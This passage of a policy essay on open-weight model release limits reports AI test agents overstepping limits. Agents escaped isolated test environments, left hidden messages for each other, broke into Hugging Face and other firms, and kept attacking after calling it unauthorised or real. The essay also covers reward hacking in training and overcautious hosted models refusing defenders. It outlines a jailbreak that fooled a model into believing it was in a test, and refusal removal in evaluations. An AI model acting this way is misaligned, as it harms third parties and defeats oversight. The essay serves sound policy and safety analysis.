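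A delay before a capability becomes openly available can be useful. GLM-5.3, which comes close to Mythos Preview at hacking, appeared in August, so the selected firms had about four months to fix flaws before anyone could download a comparable model. A delay of that length helps less with the red line on biological weapons, because no software update can protect people against a new virus.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

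The objection became much more persuasive in July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. No user had asked for the attack, and OpenAI had not published the weights of the models involved. The law firm Mishcon de Reya called it the most instructive event in the field, because neither closed weights nor OpenAI's governance had prevented it.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some of the safeguards that protect its public products. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents stuck on these tasks began looking for solutions elsewhere. They were supposed to work separately and offline, but they left messages for each other on an internal server that stored software packages, and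 used flaws in that server to reach the internet. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the server.

Between 10 and 13 July the agents used login details exposed online and flaws nobody had reported to enter Hugging Face's systems. Axios reported that they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, then kept pursuing the goal. Most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task. They continued because the published version of the test also checks how a model got its answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the extra work gained them nothing.

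An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the model's training had probably encouraged the behaviour. During one training run, agents increasingly probed the computers they were running on, and some earned rewards for answers they got by cheating.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, starting in April. The models had internet access without having to break out of the test environment, because Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the environment, had misunderstood each other. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no access.

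In the first case, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it identified the system as real at some point in its reasoning, but this never made it stop.

Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public website, where 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. It also used login details from one of those systems, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems. Early on, it reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but it then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

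The third model, which Anthropic uses only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the target as real. Anthropic is somewhat reassured that its newest model behaved best, but cautions that three separate accidents are not a controlled comparison.

Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, also during tests run by Irregular. In one case it guessed a password, and in the others it used login details it had found in public repositories, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. Google says the model stopped by itself each time. It had already got in by then, so stopping only limited the damage. MacCarthy describes the case of the fourth developer, Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights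 of the next version.

Whether any of these incidents crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depends on how one measures the harm. OpenAI's agents clearly attacked a well-known company without human direction, which is stronger evidence of the forbidden ability than any result on a simulated network. They took a limited amount, though they could have done far more damage with the same access. The Anthropic and Google cases were further from the line, because the models used basic techniques against weakly protected systems and did little lasting harm.

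The incidents are limited evidence for comparing open and hosted models, because they all happened in testing, which a developer has to do whether or not it later publishes the weights. Moonshot, which does publish them, had a similar but milder accident when Kimi K3 left its test environment without entering anyone else's systems. Anthropic also says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. The incidents are good evidence that hosting a model offers no protection against a developer that runs it carelessly, but they don't show that the same model would have been any safer with its weights published.

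### What the developers did next

Defenders of hosted models can reply that in each case the developer could act. After OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, it isolated the research model's weights, delayed its largest training runs, and strengthened its isolation of test agents and its monitoring of their reasoning. If the weights had been public, OpenAI could have isolated only its own copy.

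| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who found it | What the developer did | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 10–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | Stopped the tests, isolated the weights, delayed training | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Claude at three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 24 July | Stopped all its cyber tests, contacted those affected | 30 July |
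| An early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic, in August | Notified those affected, brought in outside investigators | 9 September |
| Gemini at three companies | May | Irregular, which told developers in late July | Made sure the companies knew, notified authorities | Mid-September |

The table gives the reply some support, more on stopping than on detection. Anthropic ended all its cyber tests on the day it first saw signs of trouble in the transcripts. OpenAI took about ten days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which was still fast compared with the others. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its three cases, and roughly seven to find a fourth, because its July review had missed a set of test sessions. Mint's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports the company's preliminary view that the fourth case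 was no more severe than the others.

Anthropic took seven months to discover what an early version of Opus 4.6 had done in January. By then, anyone had been able to download a model of similar hacking ability for weeks. GLM-5.2, which came out in June, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on separate hacking tasks run by AISI.

OpenAI also had earlier chances to act. One of its teams saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, and noticed agents on the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board, but they decided that the test could continue. After the agents' activity crashed the server in early July, the security team rebuilt it and the tests resumed, and within days the agents had built another message board. OpenAI acknowledges that the people in charge of the repair did not know what the first one meant.

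This is a failure of correction as well as detection. OpenAI controlled the agents, their written reasoning and the server for two months, yet its first repair did not work. A hosted model lets the developer try again, as OpenAI did, but a developer that has not understood the fault may repair the wrong thing.

Outsiders noticed very little of this. The exception was Hugging Face, which caught the intrusion and reported it to the police before it knew who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* dates Hugging Face's public disclosure to five days before OpenAI's. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed that Claude had been in their systems, and might never have found out if Anthropic had not told them.

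The last step of the reply, that hosted developers report their failures, therefore depends heavily on whether they choose to. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July did a great deal of good because it led Anthropic to search its own records. Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported the Gemini break-ins. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports Google's explanation that no announcement was necessary because its safety checks had worked as intended. OpenAI was not consistently open either. Its agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which it chose not to disclose until Reuters did.

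Outside investigators can make the developers' accounts more trustworthy if they see enough evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations, published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Those dates excluded the warnings of May and June and the week when the agents attacked OpenAI's own systems. For the excluded periods, the public relies mainly on OpenAI, which to its credit described the missed warnings. Anthropic promised METR broader access, including transcripts from other periods and employees who are free to share confidential information. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says that the first agreement runs for eight weeks and that either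 side can decline to extend it.

### A difference of kind or of degree?

Refusal training is weaker once a model's weights are public, but nobody should rely on it alone in closed models either.

A company that keeps its model closed can use filters, monitor accounts, correct the model and withdraw it. Better staff and tools can improve how a company uses these powers, but can't restore them to a developer that has published its model.

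The objection is strongest on how well hosted developers use the power they have. A developer that takes seven months to detect failures, or keeps them to itself, gets little of the benefit in practice. Hosting also leaves most of the evidence with the company that has the most to lose from publishing it. Because the most capable models tend to be hosted, their developers' accidents can involve more dangerous agents than any accident so far with a released model.

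The powers are also more useful for some red lines than for others. Withdrawing a model stops further attacks from it, which helps against a cyber campaign that lasts for weeks. It helps less with the weapons line, because the provider can keep the next user from getting the same answer but can't take back one that a user has already saved. If a hosted model crossed the self-replication line by copying its weights to a machine outside its developer's control, the developer couldn't withdraw that copy and would be in much the same position as if it had published the weights. Anthropic says that Claude did not copy itself out in any of its three July cases.

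## What do opponents of release limits propose instead?

Opponents of release limits want developers to stay free to publish weights, and many of them want governments to act against people who misuse models instead. Publishing weights does have the benefits they describe. In one emergency, an open-weight model did defensive work that hosted models had refused. But if developers may publish, somebody else has to stop the forbidden act. Suppliers of materials could sometimes stop people from making weapons, and cloud providers could to some extent stop models from self-replicating. For many cyberattacks, there may be nobody who could notice in time.

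### The July letter

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the US government was reportedly weighing an order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, as Sharma described in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026). Technology companies responded on 24 July with *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter organised by Nvidia and hosted by Microsoft. It had 25 corporate signatories at first, according to NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, and more than 230 signatories by September. Anthropic declined to sign. OpenAI and Google signed a few days after it was published, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026).

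The signatories accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still think prohibition is the wrong response, because open weights have large benefits and closed models also fail.

Cost is the easiest benefit to measure. American models can cost up to 30 times more per token than Chinese ones when companies pay to use them over the internet, according to a congressional report that Uren (2026) discusses in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. In August, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure leaves out companies that run models on their own machines. But OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most, and NDTV reported that large companies' use of open models had fallen.

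Open weights also free customers from dependence on a single provider. Anysphere, the company behind the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The US order that made Anthropic disable Fable 5 in June strengthened this argument. Lawfare noted that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model that any company could download and run anywhere. At a summit that month, President Macron warned that the United States would harm its own AI companies if it could switch off their models overnight, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Hosted models are easier to correct because they can be withdrawn, which is also the risk these customers want to avoid.

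The signatories also worry about concentration of power. If a few closed models do most of the world's work, each one is a single point of failure. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a similar argument in an essay in August, when Meta published the weights of a smaller model. Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that downloaded models run on, and Meta earns its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models whose weights they keep private.

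These benefits are a strong argument against banning open weights altogether, but a weaker one against a limit that applies only to models that fail a test for dangerous abilities. A shop that wants a cheap customer service assistant doesn't need one that can attack a web browser. The conflict is greater for programming, where the skill companies pay for is also useful for attacks.

### Does openness make models safer?

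The signatories also claim that publishing weights improves safety, because many outsiders can find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Researchers do rely on open models, which featured in 44% of this year's research papers that used a single family of models, according to one study that NDTV cites. The claim also draws on experience with open-source software, whose code anyone can read and repair. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that this scrutiny produces more resilient software than any one institution can.

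The comparison with software fails because a repair only works if the user installs it. The owner of a flawed web server wants the repaired version, but an attacker using a model to help build a weapon prefers the old one. Outside scrutiny therefore protects users from faults that harm them, such as biased or insecure answers, much better than it protects the public from users who want to cause harm.

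A test by the security company Mindgard illustrates the difficulty. In September 2026 its researchers tampered with the standing instructions of Kimi K2.6, convinced the model that it was in a safe test environment, and obtained instructions for bombs and chemical weapons, CBS News reported. The work took a week. Mindgard told Moonshot and had heard nothing back by the time of the report. Even a prompt repair would not have changed the copies already downloaded. (Mindgard did not show that the instructions would have worked.)

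The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in November that the greater risk at present is that the government will harm innovation and liberty by favouring one kind of model over another. It accepts that concerns about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in some infrastructure are valid, but thinks policymakers should address them without singling out openness. It also cites a January study in which open models reached more than 90% of closed models' performance. That is a good reason to use open models, but a model that is nearly as capable is also nearly as dangerous once somebody removes its refusals, a problem that Cato does not discuss.

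Cato also cites the July attack on Hugging Face, saying that open models helped the victim. It wrongly attributes the attack to Claude rather than OpenAI's models, but the mistake does not affect its point.

### The investigation at Hugging Face

The attackers left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse it with hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that these safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines. They reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days, and none of the passwords and keys in the log left the company's systems.

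After the breach at Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). David Sacks, an AI adviser to the White House, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform without trouble. He said Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after American models refused, an account that SiliconANGLE (2026) traced to a single developer's claim. Hugging Face itself drew a narrower conclusion, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware. It added that the episode was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

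Hosted providers could solve part of the problem by vetting defenders in advance and relaxing the filters for them, as Anthropic does for its partners with Mythos 5. But a small company that discovers an intrusion would probably not have been vetted. It might also be unwilling, or legally unable, to send stolen credentials to another company. Such a company could run an open-weight model itself, an advantage that no hosted service can fully match.

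But the model used, GLM-5.2, was about four months behind the best hosted models at hacking when Z.ai released it, and reading a log is easier than carrying out the attack it records. A release limit adopted now would not remove existing copies of GLM-5.2. The case shows that defenders need a good open model, but it is much weaker evidence that they need the weights of each new model as soon as it exists. The signatories would answer that defenders have to keep up as attackers improve.

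### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, answered the letter within days in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also rejected banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones planning attacks. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, a danger that is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights.

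For misuse, Amodei proposes mandatory tests before release, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). The tests would apply to every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, but not to less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. He thinks the tests would have to be global to work, so China's government would need to take part. He considers this possible because China also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

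He disagrees with the letter about who gains from wide access. He thinks it "at least as likely" that attackers will gain more than defenders, and biology worries him most. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, and he gives the American programme to develop and distribute Covid vaccines as an example. Nobody can distribute immunity the way a software company can repair a flaw and send the repair to its customers in days.

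There is little evidence for this prediction about future models. The only randomised laboratory trial found that mid-2025 models helped novices little. But the argument depends only on the difference in speed between attack and defence, which is well established for pandemics, and on some chance that a future model will give novices the help they lack.

Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, accuses Anthropic of claiming to oppose a ban on open models while wanting to "ban everything that makes them good". He is partly right, because a test that applies equally to open and closed models may affect them differently. A hosted model with dangerous abilities may pass because of its filters and monitoring, whereas an open-weight model would need a worst-case evaluation. If developers aren't allowed to publish a model that fails, mandatory testing becomes a release limit. Amodei doesn't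 say in his post what should happen to such a model. He thinks the tests should show whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk, for instance with removable modules.

The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. The signatories also ask for rigorous evaluation, and for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The two sides disagree about when the evidence is needed. If protections must wait until someone has demonstrated a harm, a government can learn from a wave of cyberattacks and respond, though only after considerable damage, but its response to a pandemic would come too late.

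Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open weights carry special risks, but wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers who deliver open models that meet set criteria for performance and safety. He also wants it to share with China methods for making such models safer. These measures could give companies a good reason to choose a safer model, but attackers could keep using whichever model helped them most.

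### Licences and prosecution

If developers can publish models freely, someone else has to enforce each red line. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea*, by the lawyer JP Schnapper-Casteras, sums up the principle as "conduct, not code". His examples are laws against credential fraud and trade-secret theft, and limits on who may obtain advanced chips. These measures mostly protect American companies from imitators, so they don't show that the same approach would work for a red line on weapons.

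A licence applies when someone downloads a model, and its terms restrain those who have something to lose in court. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with the company, and Meta's licence for Llama also restricts some commercial uses, according to Sharma. These clauses protect revenue, but a developer could use similar ones to require large hosts to run filters or check their customers. This would be worthwhile because a large host serves so many people. But an anonymous attacker will ignore the terms, and the developer will rarely find out. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits practically any use, so it has no such terms to enforce.

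Criminal law can punish the person who does the harm, wherever the help came from. Punishment usually comes after the harm, though the police can arrest someone for preparing an attack if they learn of it. The provider of a hosted model might warn them, but a model running on a private computer has no provider to do so. The authorities must also be able to identify and arrest a suspect. Hugging Face, for example, could not name one when it reported the intrusion into its systems. Threats of punishment have little effect on someone who expects to die in an attack, or on hackers whose own government protects them.

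### Websites and cloud providers

Websites that offer copies of models modified to remove refusals could take them down. Most casual users looking for such a model would probably then give up or settle for the original. But the websites would have to find the copies that aren't labelled as modified, and removal would also affect the security researchers who use these models. People who can't find a copy could still make one, and another website, perhaps in another country, could offer the removed copies again.

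A government could go further and make websites liable for certain original models too. This would stop the main channels from distributing the weights, so it would be a release limit on distributors instead of developers. It would also face legal obstacles in the United States. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted so far concerns what the government itself buys or uses. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether the US constitution protects weights as speech, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system either way.

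The International Center for Law and Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers underrate cloud services, identity systems and monitoring as places to control AI. Cloud providers rent out the hardware that the largest models need, and they can check who a customer is before renting out any chips and cut the customer off later. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Congress has been considering a bill that would bring some foreign use of American data centres under export law, which would require more such checks.

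A provider can know who a customer is without knowing what the customer is doing. A rented server running GLM-5.3 for a hospital looks much like one running it for a criminal. The provider could inspect the model's inputs and outputs, but customers rent private servers largely so that nobody reads their data. Identity checks work best against customers already on a list, such as sanctioned companies, and do little to stop a first-time attacker.

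Many models can run without rented hardware. Meta's Muse Glimmer, published in August, has 30 billion weights, which take up about 30 gigabytes at one byte each. That is a small fraction of what GLM-5.3 needs, and people can compress the weights further. Hedlin notes that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device. If small models keep improving, cloud providers will be able to prevent less of the misuse.

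### Export controls

An export control requires a licence to send a product, or give access to it, across a border. In June 2026 the US government applied one to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it worked because Anthropic could shut off access. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

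A US rule of January 2025 requires a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but it does not cover open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* confirms. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* links the exemption to the practical problem that nobody can contain the weights after publication. According to the National Law Review, the government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, though it never formally repealed it. The paradox in the title of Gomes's article is that, if the rule were enforced, a company would need permission to send a powerful closed model to one foreign customer but could give an equally powerful model to the whole world by publishing it.

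Government controls could still make a difference at two points. Governments can restrict the supply of advanced chips before a model is trained. Amodei favours this partly because it slows the training of models that American law can't reach. Chip restrictions affect developers rather than the people who misuse models, and they do nothing about models that already exist. Governments can also require a licence to release the weights just before publication, an idea China is considering for its own most advanced models. But that requirement is itself a release limit, so opponents who rely on export controls as an alternative must mean controls on chips.

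An article in Just Security called export controls on open models porous and likely to disrupt innovation. It proposed assessing each model's risk and choosing an appropriate way to release it. The article opposes deciding by nationality who may have a model, but that position is compatible with withholding a dangerous model from everyone.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, and laboratories commonly buy DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening can stop an attacker before they have made anything dangerous. Unlike a safeguard inside a model, it works the same way whether the attacker got help from an open-weight model, a hosted one or a textbook.

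Screening misses orders placed with suppliers that don't check them, so it needs rules that apply in every country with a DNA industry. It also misses people who can make DNA themselves or already have access to the organism, and it is less reliable for sequences that resemble nothing on the list. A malicious employee at a respectable laboratory might pass the customer check. If Amodei is right that widely available materials may be enough, screening would miss some of the worst cases.

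### Which control fits which red line

The ratings in the table are rough judgements of how much each control could add once a model's weights are public.

| Point of control | Help with weapons | Serious cyberattacks | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Little, except through large hosts | Little, except through large hosts | Some, for companies that run agents carelessly |
| Criminal law | Some deterrence, often too late | Some, where police can find and arrest the attacker | Some, for reckless operators |
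| Websites with modified copies | Slows casual users | Slows casual users | Little, since an unmodified model can copy itself |
| Cloud providers | Little, as they see customers but not questions | Some, for large models | Potentially a lot, for large models |
| Export controls on weights | None | None | None |
| Screening of DNA orders | Potentially a lot for biological weapons, none for others | None | None |

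The opponents' approach suits weapons best, because making one takes more than advice. Nuclear weapons need material that states guard closely, so even someone with a model's perfect explanation of the design would be far from having one. Many chemical weapons need ingredients whose sale governments can monitor. Biological weapons are the hardest of the three to control through materials, since a living organism can reproduce and a small sample may be enough. They are also the weapons for which help from a model is most worrying. The need for practical skill is a further obstacle, as the randomised trial showed.

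Cyberattacks have no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because an attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a model, and may own all three. If the model is too large to run at home, a cloud provider has a chance to intervene, but it would have to recognise an attack among customers using similar tools for ordinary security work. For this red line, opponents are in effect proposing better defence. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, the International Center for Law and Economics argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools spread widely. That can work for a company whose security team repairs flaws promptly, but it would do less for a local clinic with old software. One successful attack on a water company could be serious enough to cross the Beijing line.

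Self-replication is different because there may be no criminal to prosecute. But a copy of a large model needs a lot of expensive hardware to run, and models already had trouble with cloud providers' identity checks in the UK institute's tests. Requiring a named, reachable person to be responsible for every large hardware rental would make this obstacle more reliable. It would also give the authorities someone to contact if an agent kept running after it should have stopped. The rule would not help against a small model that spread to people's own computers, or a large one that used stolen accounts.

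## How would a red line be written as a limit on release?

A developer can turn a red line into a release limit by deciding in advance which test result would rule out publication, then making a deliberately dangerous copy of its model and testing that copy. OpenAI did most of this with gpt-oss in 2025. Failing the test is a good reason to withhold a model, but passing is weaker evidence that the model is safe to release, because other people can keep improving it for as long as its weights are available.

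### From a prohibition to a test

"No system may help build a weapon" gives a developer nothing to measure. For biological weapons, the developer could get from there to a decision in seven steps:

1. Name the harm. "A weapon" has to become something specific, such as a person without laboratory training producing a known virus that could start an epidemic.
2. Name the ability that makes the harm possible. Novices can already find published methods, so what stops them may be working out why an experiment failed. A model that can tell them is more dangerous than one that recites textbooks.
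3. Remove the safeguards, so that the test measures what the model can do and not what it agrees to do.
4. Train the ability up, as an attacker might, with specialist data and useful tools.
5. Measure the result with tests that stand in for the harm.
6. Compare the score with a threshold that the developer fixed before it knew the score.
7. Decide. If the score is over the threshold, the developer keeps the weights private or releases them only in stages.

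A worst-case evaluation removes a model's safeguards and trains it further in the dangerous ability, which can greatly change the result. When OpenAI gave the finished gpt-oss model long questions about creating biological threats, the model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the test did not measure its ability. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored above the company's estimate for human experts.

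How hard testers should try depends on whom they want to guard against. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* distinguishes ordinary users who don't change the weights, skilled developers with a single powerful computer, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to a model developer. The most useful attacker to imitate is one who could improve the model a great deal but could not have built it. Testing against ordinary users alone would make little sense, since they can download a copy that a professional team has modified. A state that can train an equally good model itself gains little from the download.

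Measurement involves less guesswork for cyberattacks and self-replication, which testers can observe fairly directly in simulations. A threshold for biological weapons always includes a judgement about how much a model that scores well on written questions would help someone in a laboratory.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, together with a study of the worst someone might do with them. In that study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined a strong attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing power, but could not build such a model from scratch. Training the original model took 2.1 million chip-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At three dollars per chip-hour, that would cost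 about 6.3 million dollars.

The researchers removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding the behaviour the trainer wants, in this case complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general scientific ability.

For biology, they then trained the model to search the web while it worked and to answer specialist questions. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. The team therefore had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real instructions, and trained gpt-oss to find them. They tested the result in four ways:

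| Test | Level of human experts | gpt-oss after the training |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% for a strong individual, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory instructions | 54% | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished instructions, written by scientists for this test | 36.4% | Below |

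OpenAI compared these scores with those of a version of o3 without refusals. o3 was one of its best hosted models at the time. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and did worse on the other three. In the model card, which used a slightly later version of gpt-oss, o3 was ahead on the multiple-choice test too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives the gap as 1.2 percentage points. The comparison mattered because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level defined in its safety policy. For biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat.

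The team also compared the modified gpt-oss with three other open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It was generally the strongest, but on most tests at least one of the others came close. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training, and the company published the weights.

Cyber training achieved much less. The researchers trained the model on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on harder ones written for professionals. Any improvement was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated networks without hints. Removing refusals couldn't help, because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as running out of time, misusing tools and abandoning good ideas too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated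 that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network probably couldn't.

OpenAI carried out the measuring steps thoroughly, but its threshold was too loose for a release limit. The modified model beat the experts on one biology test, fell between two definitions of expert level on another, and was below expert level on two others. OpenAI calls its expert levels "indicative", and it published no rule for combining them. The researchers said their study did not settle the level of risk, which OpenAI judges by weighing test scores with other considerations. So an outsider could not have known beforehand which scores would have stopped the release.

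OpenAI let outsiders check the method. METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang read a draft, saw unpublished details and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 of them as most urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of those 12. One result was the test built from unpublished instructions, which a model can't pass by remembering web pages.

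Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown software flaws, and their tools were simple. They also did not put back the weapons-related text that OpenAI had filtered out before training. However, they did not give the rival open-weight models the same dangerous training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous in comparison than it probably was.

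Few developers do anything similar. As of early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026 against four evaluation practices they had proposed for open weights. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

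### A framework with three zones

Concordia AI and Z.ai's framework, published in November 2026, provides a more general procedure for adapting existing red lines to open weights, based on four dimensions. One of the two organisations publishes the weights of its best models.

The deployment environment is where people run a model and who, if anyone, oversees them. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause the harm, including criminals, careless users and faults in the model. The enabling capability is the ability that makes the harm possible. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for instance because companies screen DNA orders or repair software quickly. A model crosses the threshold when its environment, the likely threats and its capability together create more danger than society can absorb.

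Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that the same ability is more dangerous in an open-weight model, because its developer cannot monitor its use or exclude anyone. They therefore want testers to judge a hosted model as its provider runs it, and an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. They also recommend setting thresholds at a lower level of ability for open-weight models.

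A worst-case evaluation and a lower threshold partly serve the same purpose. Testers can't be certain that they have found the most dangerous version of a model, so a lower threshold guards against attacks they didn't think of. If they could be certain, much of the reason for a lower threshold would disappear. The lower threshold also allows for the larger number of people who will attempt attacks.

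The framework then sorts models into zones, each with a decision attached:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if someone removes the safeguards or trains the model to do harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and watch for reports of problems |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with further measures | Release in stages or to selected people, or host the model while assessing whether to publish |
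| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a red line | Suspend or postpone the release until a new evaluation |

The red zone is in effect a limit on release, and a model does not qualify as green just because it refused every request on the day it was published. The yellow zone differs most from its equivalent for hosted models, which developers can usually make acceptable by checking customers and filtering requests. For open weights, yellow means in practice that the developer should not publish them to everyone yet.

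The framework is weaker as an enforceable rule. It sets no scores for the boundaries between zones and recommends a "holistic judgment" across the four dimensions. Concordia AI and Z.ai accept that developers with different risk tolerances will reach different conclusions about the same model. That is hard to reconcile with a red line, which is supposed to apply to everyone in the same way. Including societal resilience makes sense, since an attack on a software flaw that everyone has patched does little damage. But resilience is difficult to measure, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to be optimistic about it.

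### One model, two decisions

The same model can pass as a hosted service and fail as a release, as this example with invented numbers shows. Suppose experts build a test, scored from 0 to 100, of how well a model helps a novice with the hardest step in producing a dangerous virus. They decide that a score of 50 would mean substantial help, so a hosted model must score below 50. A model whose weights the developer wants to publish must score below 40, to leave room for attacks that the testers didn't try.

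| What the testers measured (invented) | Score | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hosted model with all its safeguards, after a month of attempts to get around them | 15 | 50 | Pass |
| The weights with refusals removed | 38 | 40 | Pass |
| The weights with refusals removed and the ability trained up | 56 | 40 | Fail |

The developer may offer this model as a service but may not publish its weights. The middle row shows why the training step matters. A developer that only removed the refusals would have published a model that a skilled attacker could raise to 56, well above the level at which the experts expect substantial help.

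The hosted model passes only as long as its safeguards work. If someone found a trick that made it give answers scoring 56 points, the provider would have to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model. The hosted model is allowed to pass only because the provider can do either.

### Compared with what?

Now suppose another company's open-weight model is already available and scores 52 after the same treatment. (This number is invented too.) Publishing the new model would add only four points to what an attacker can already get, so its marginal risk is small even though it is over the limit.

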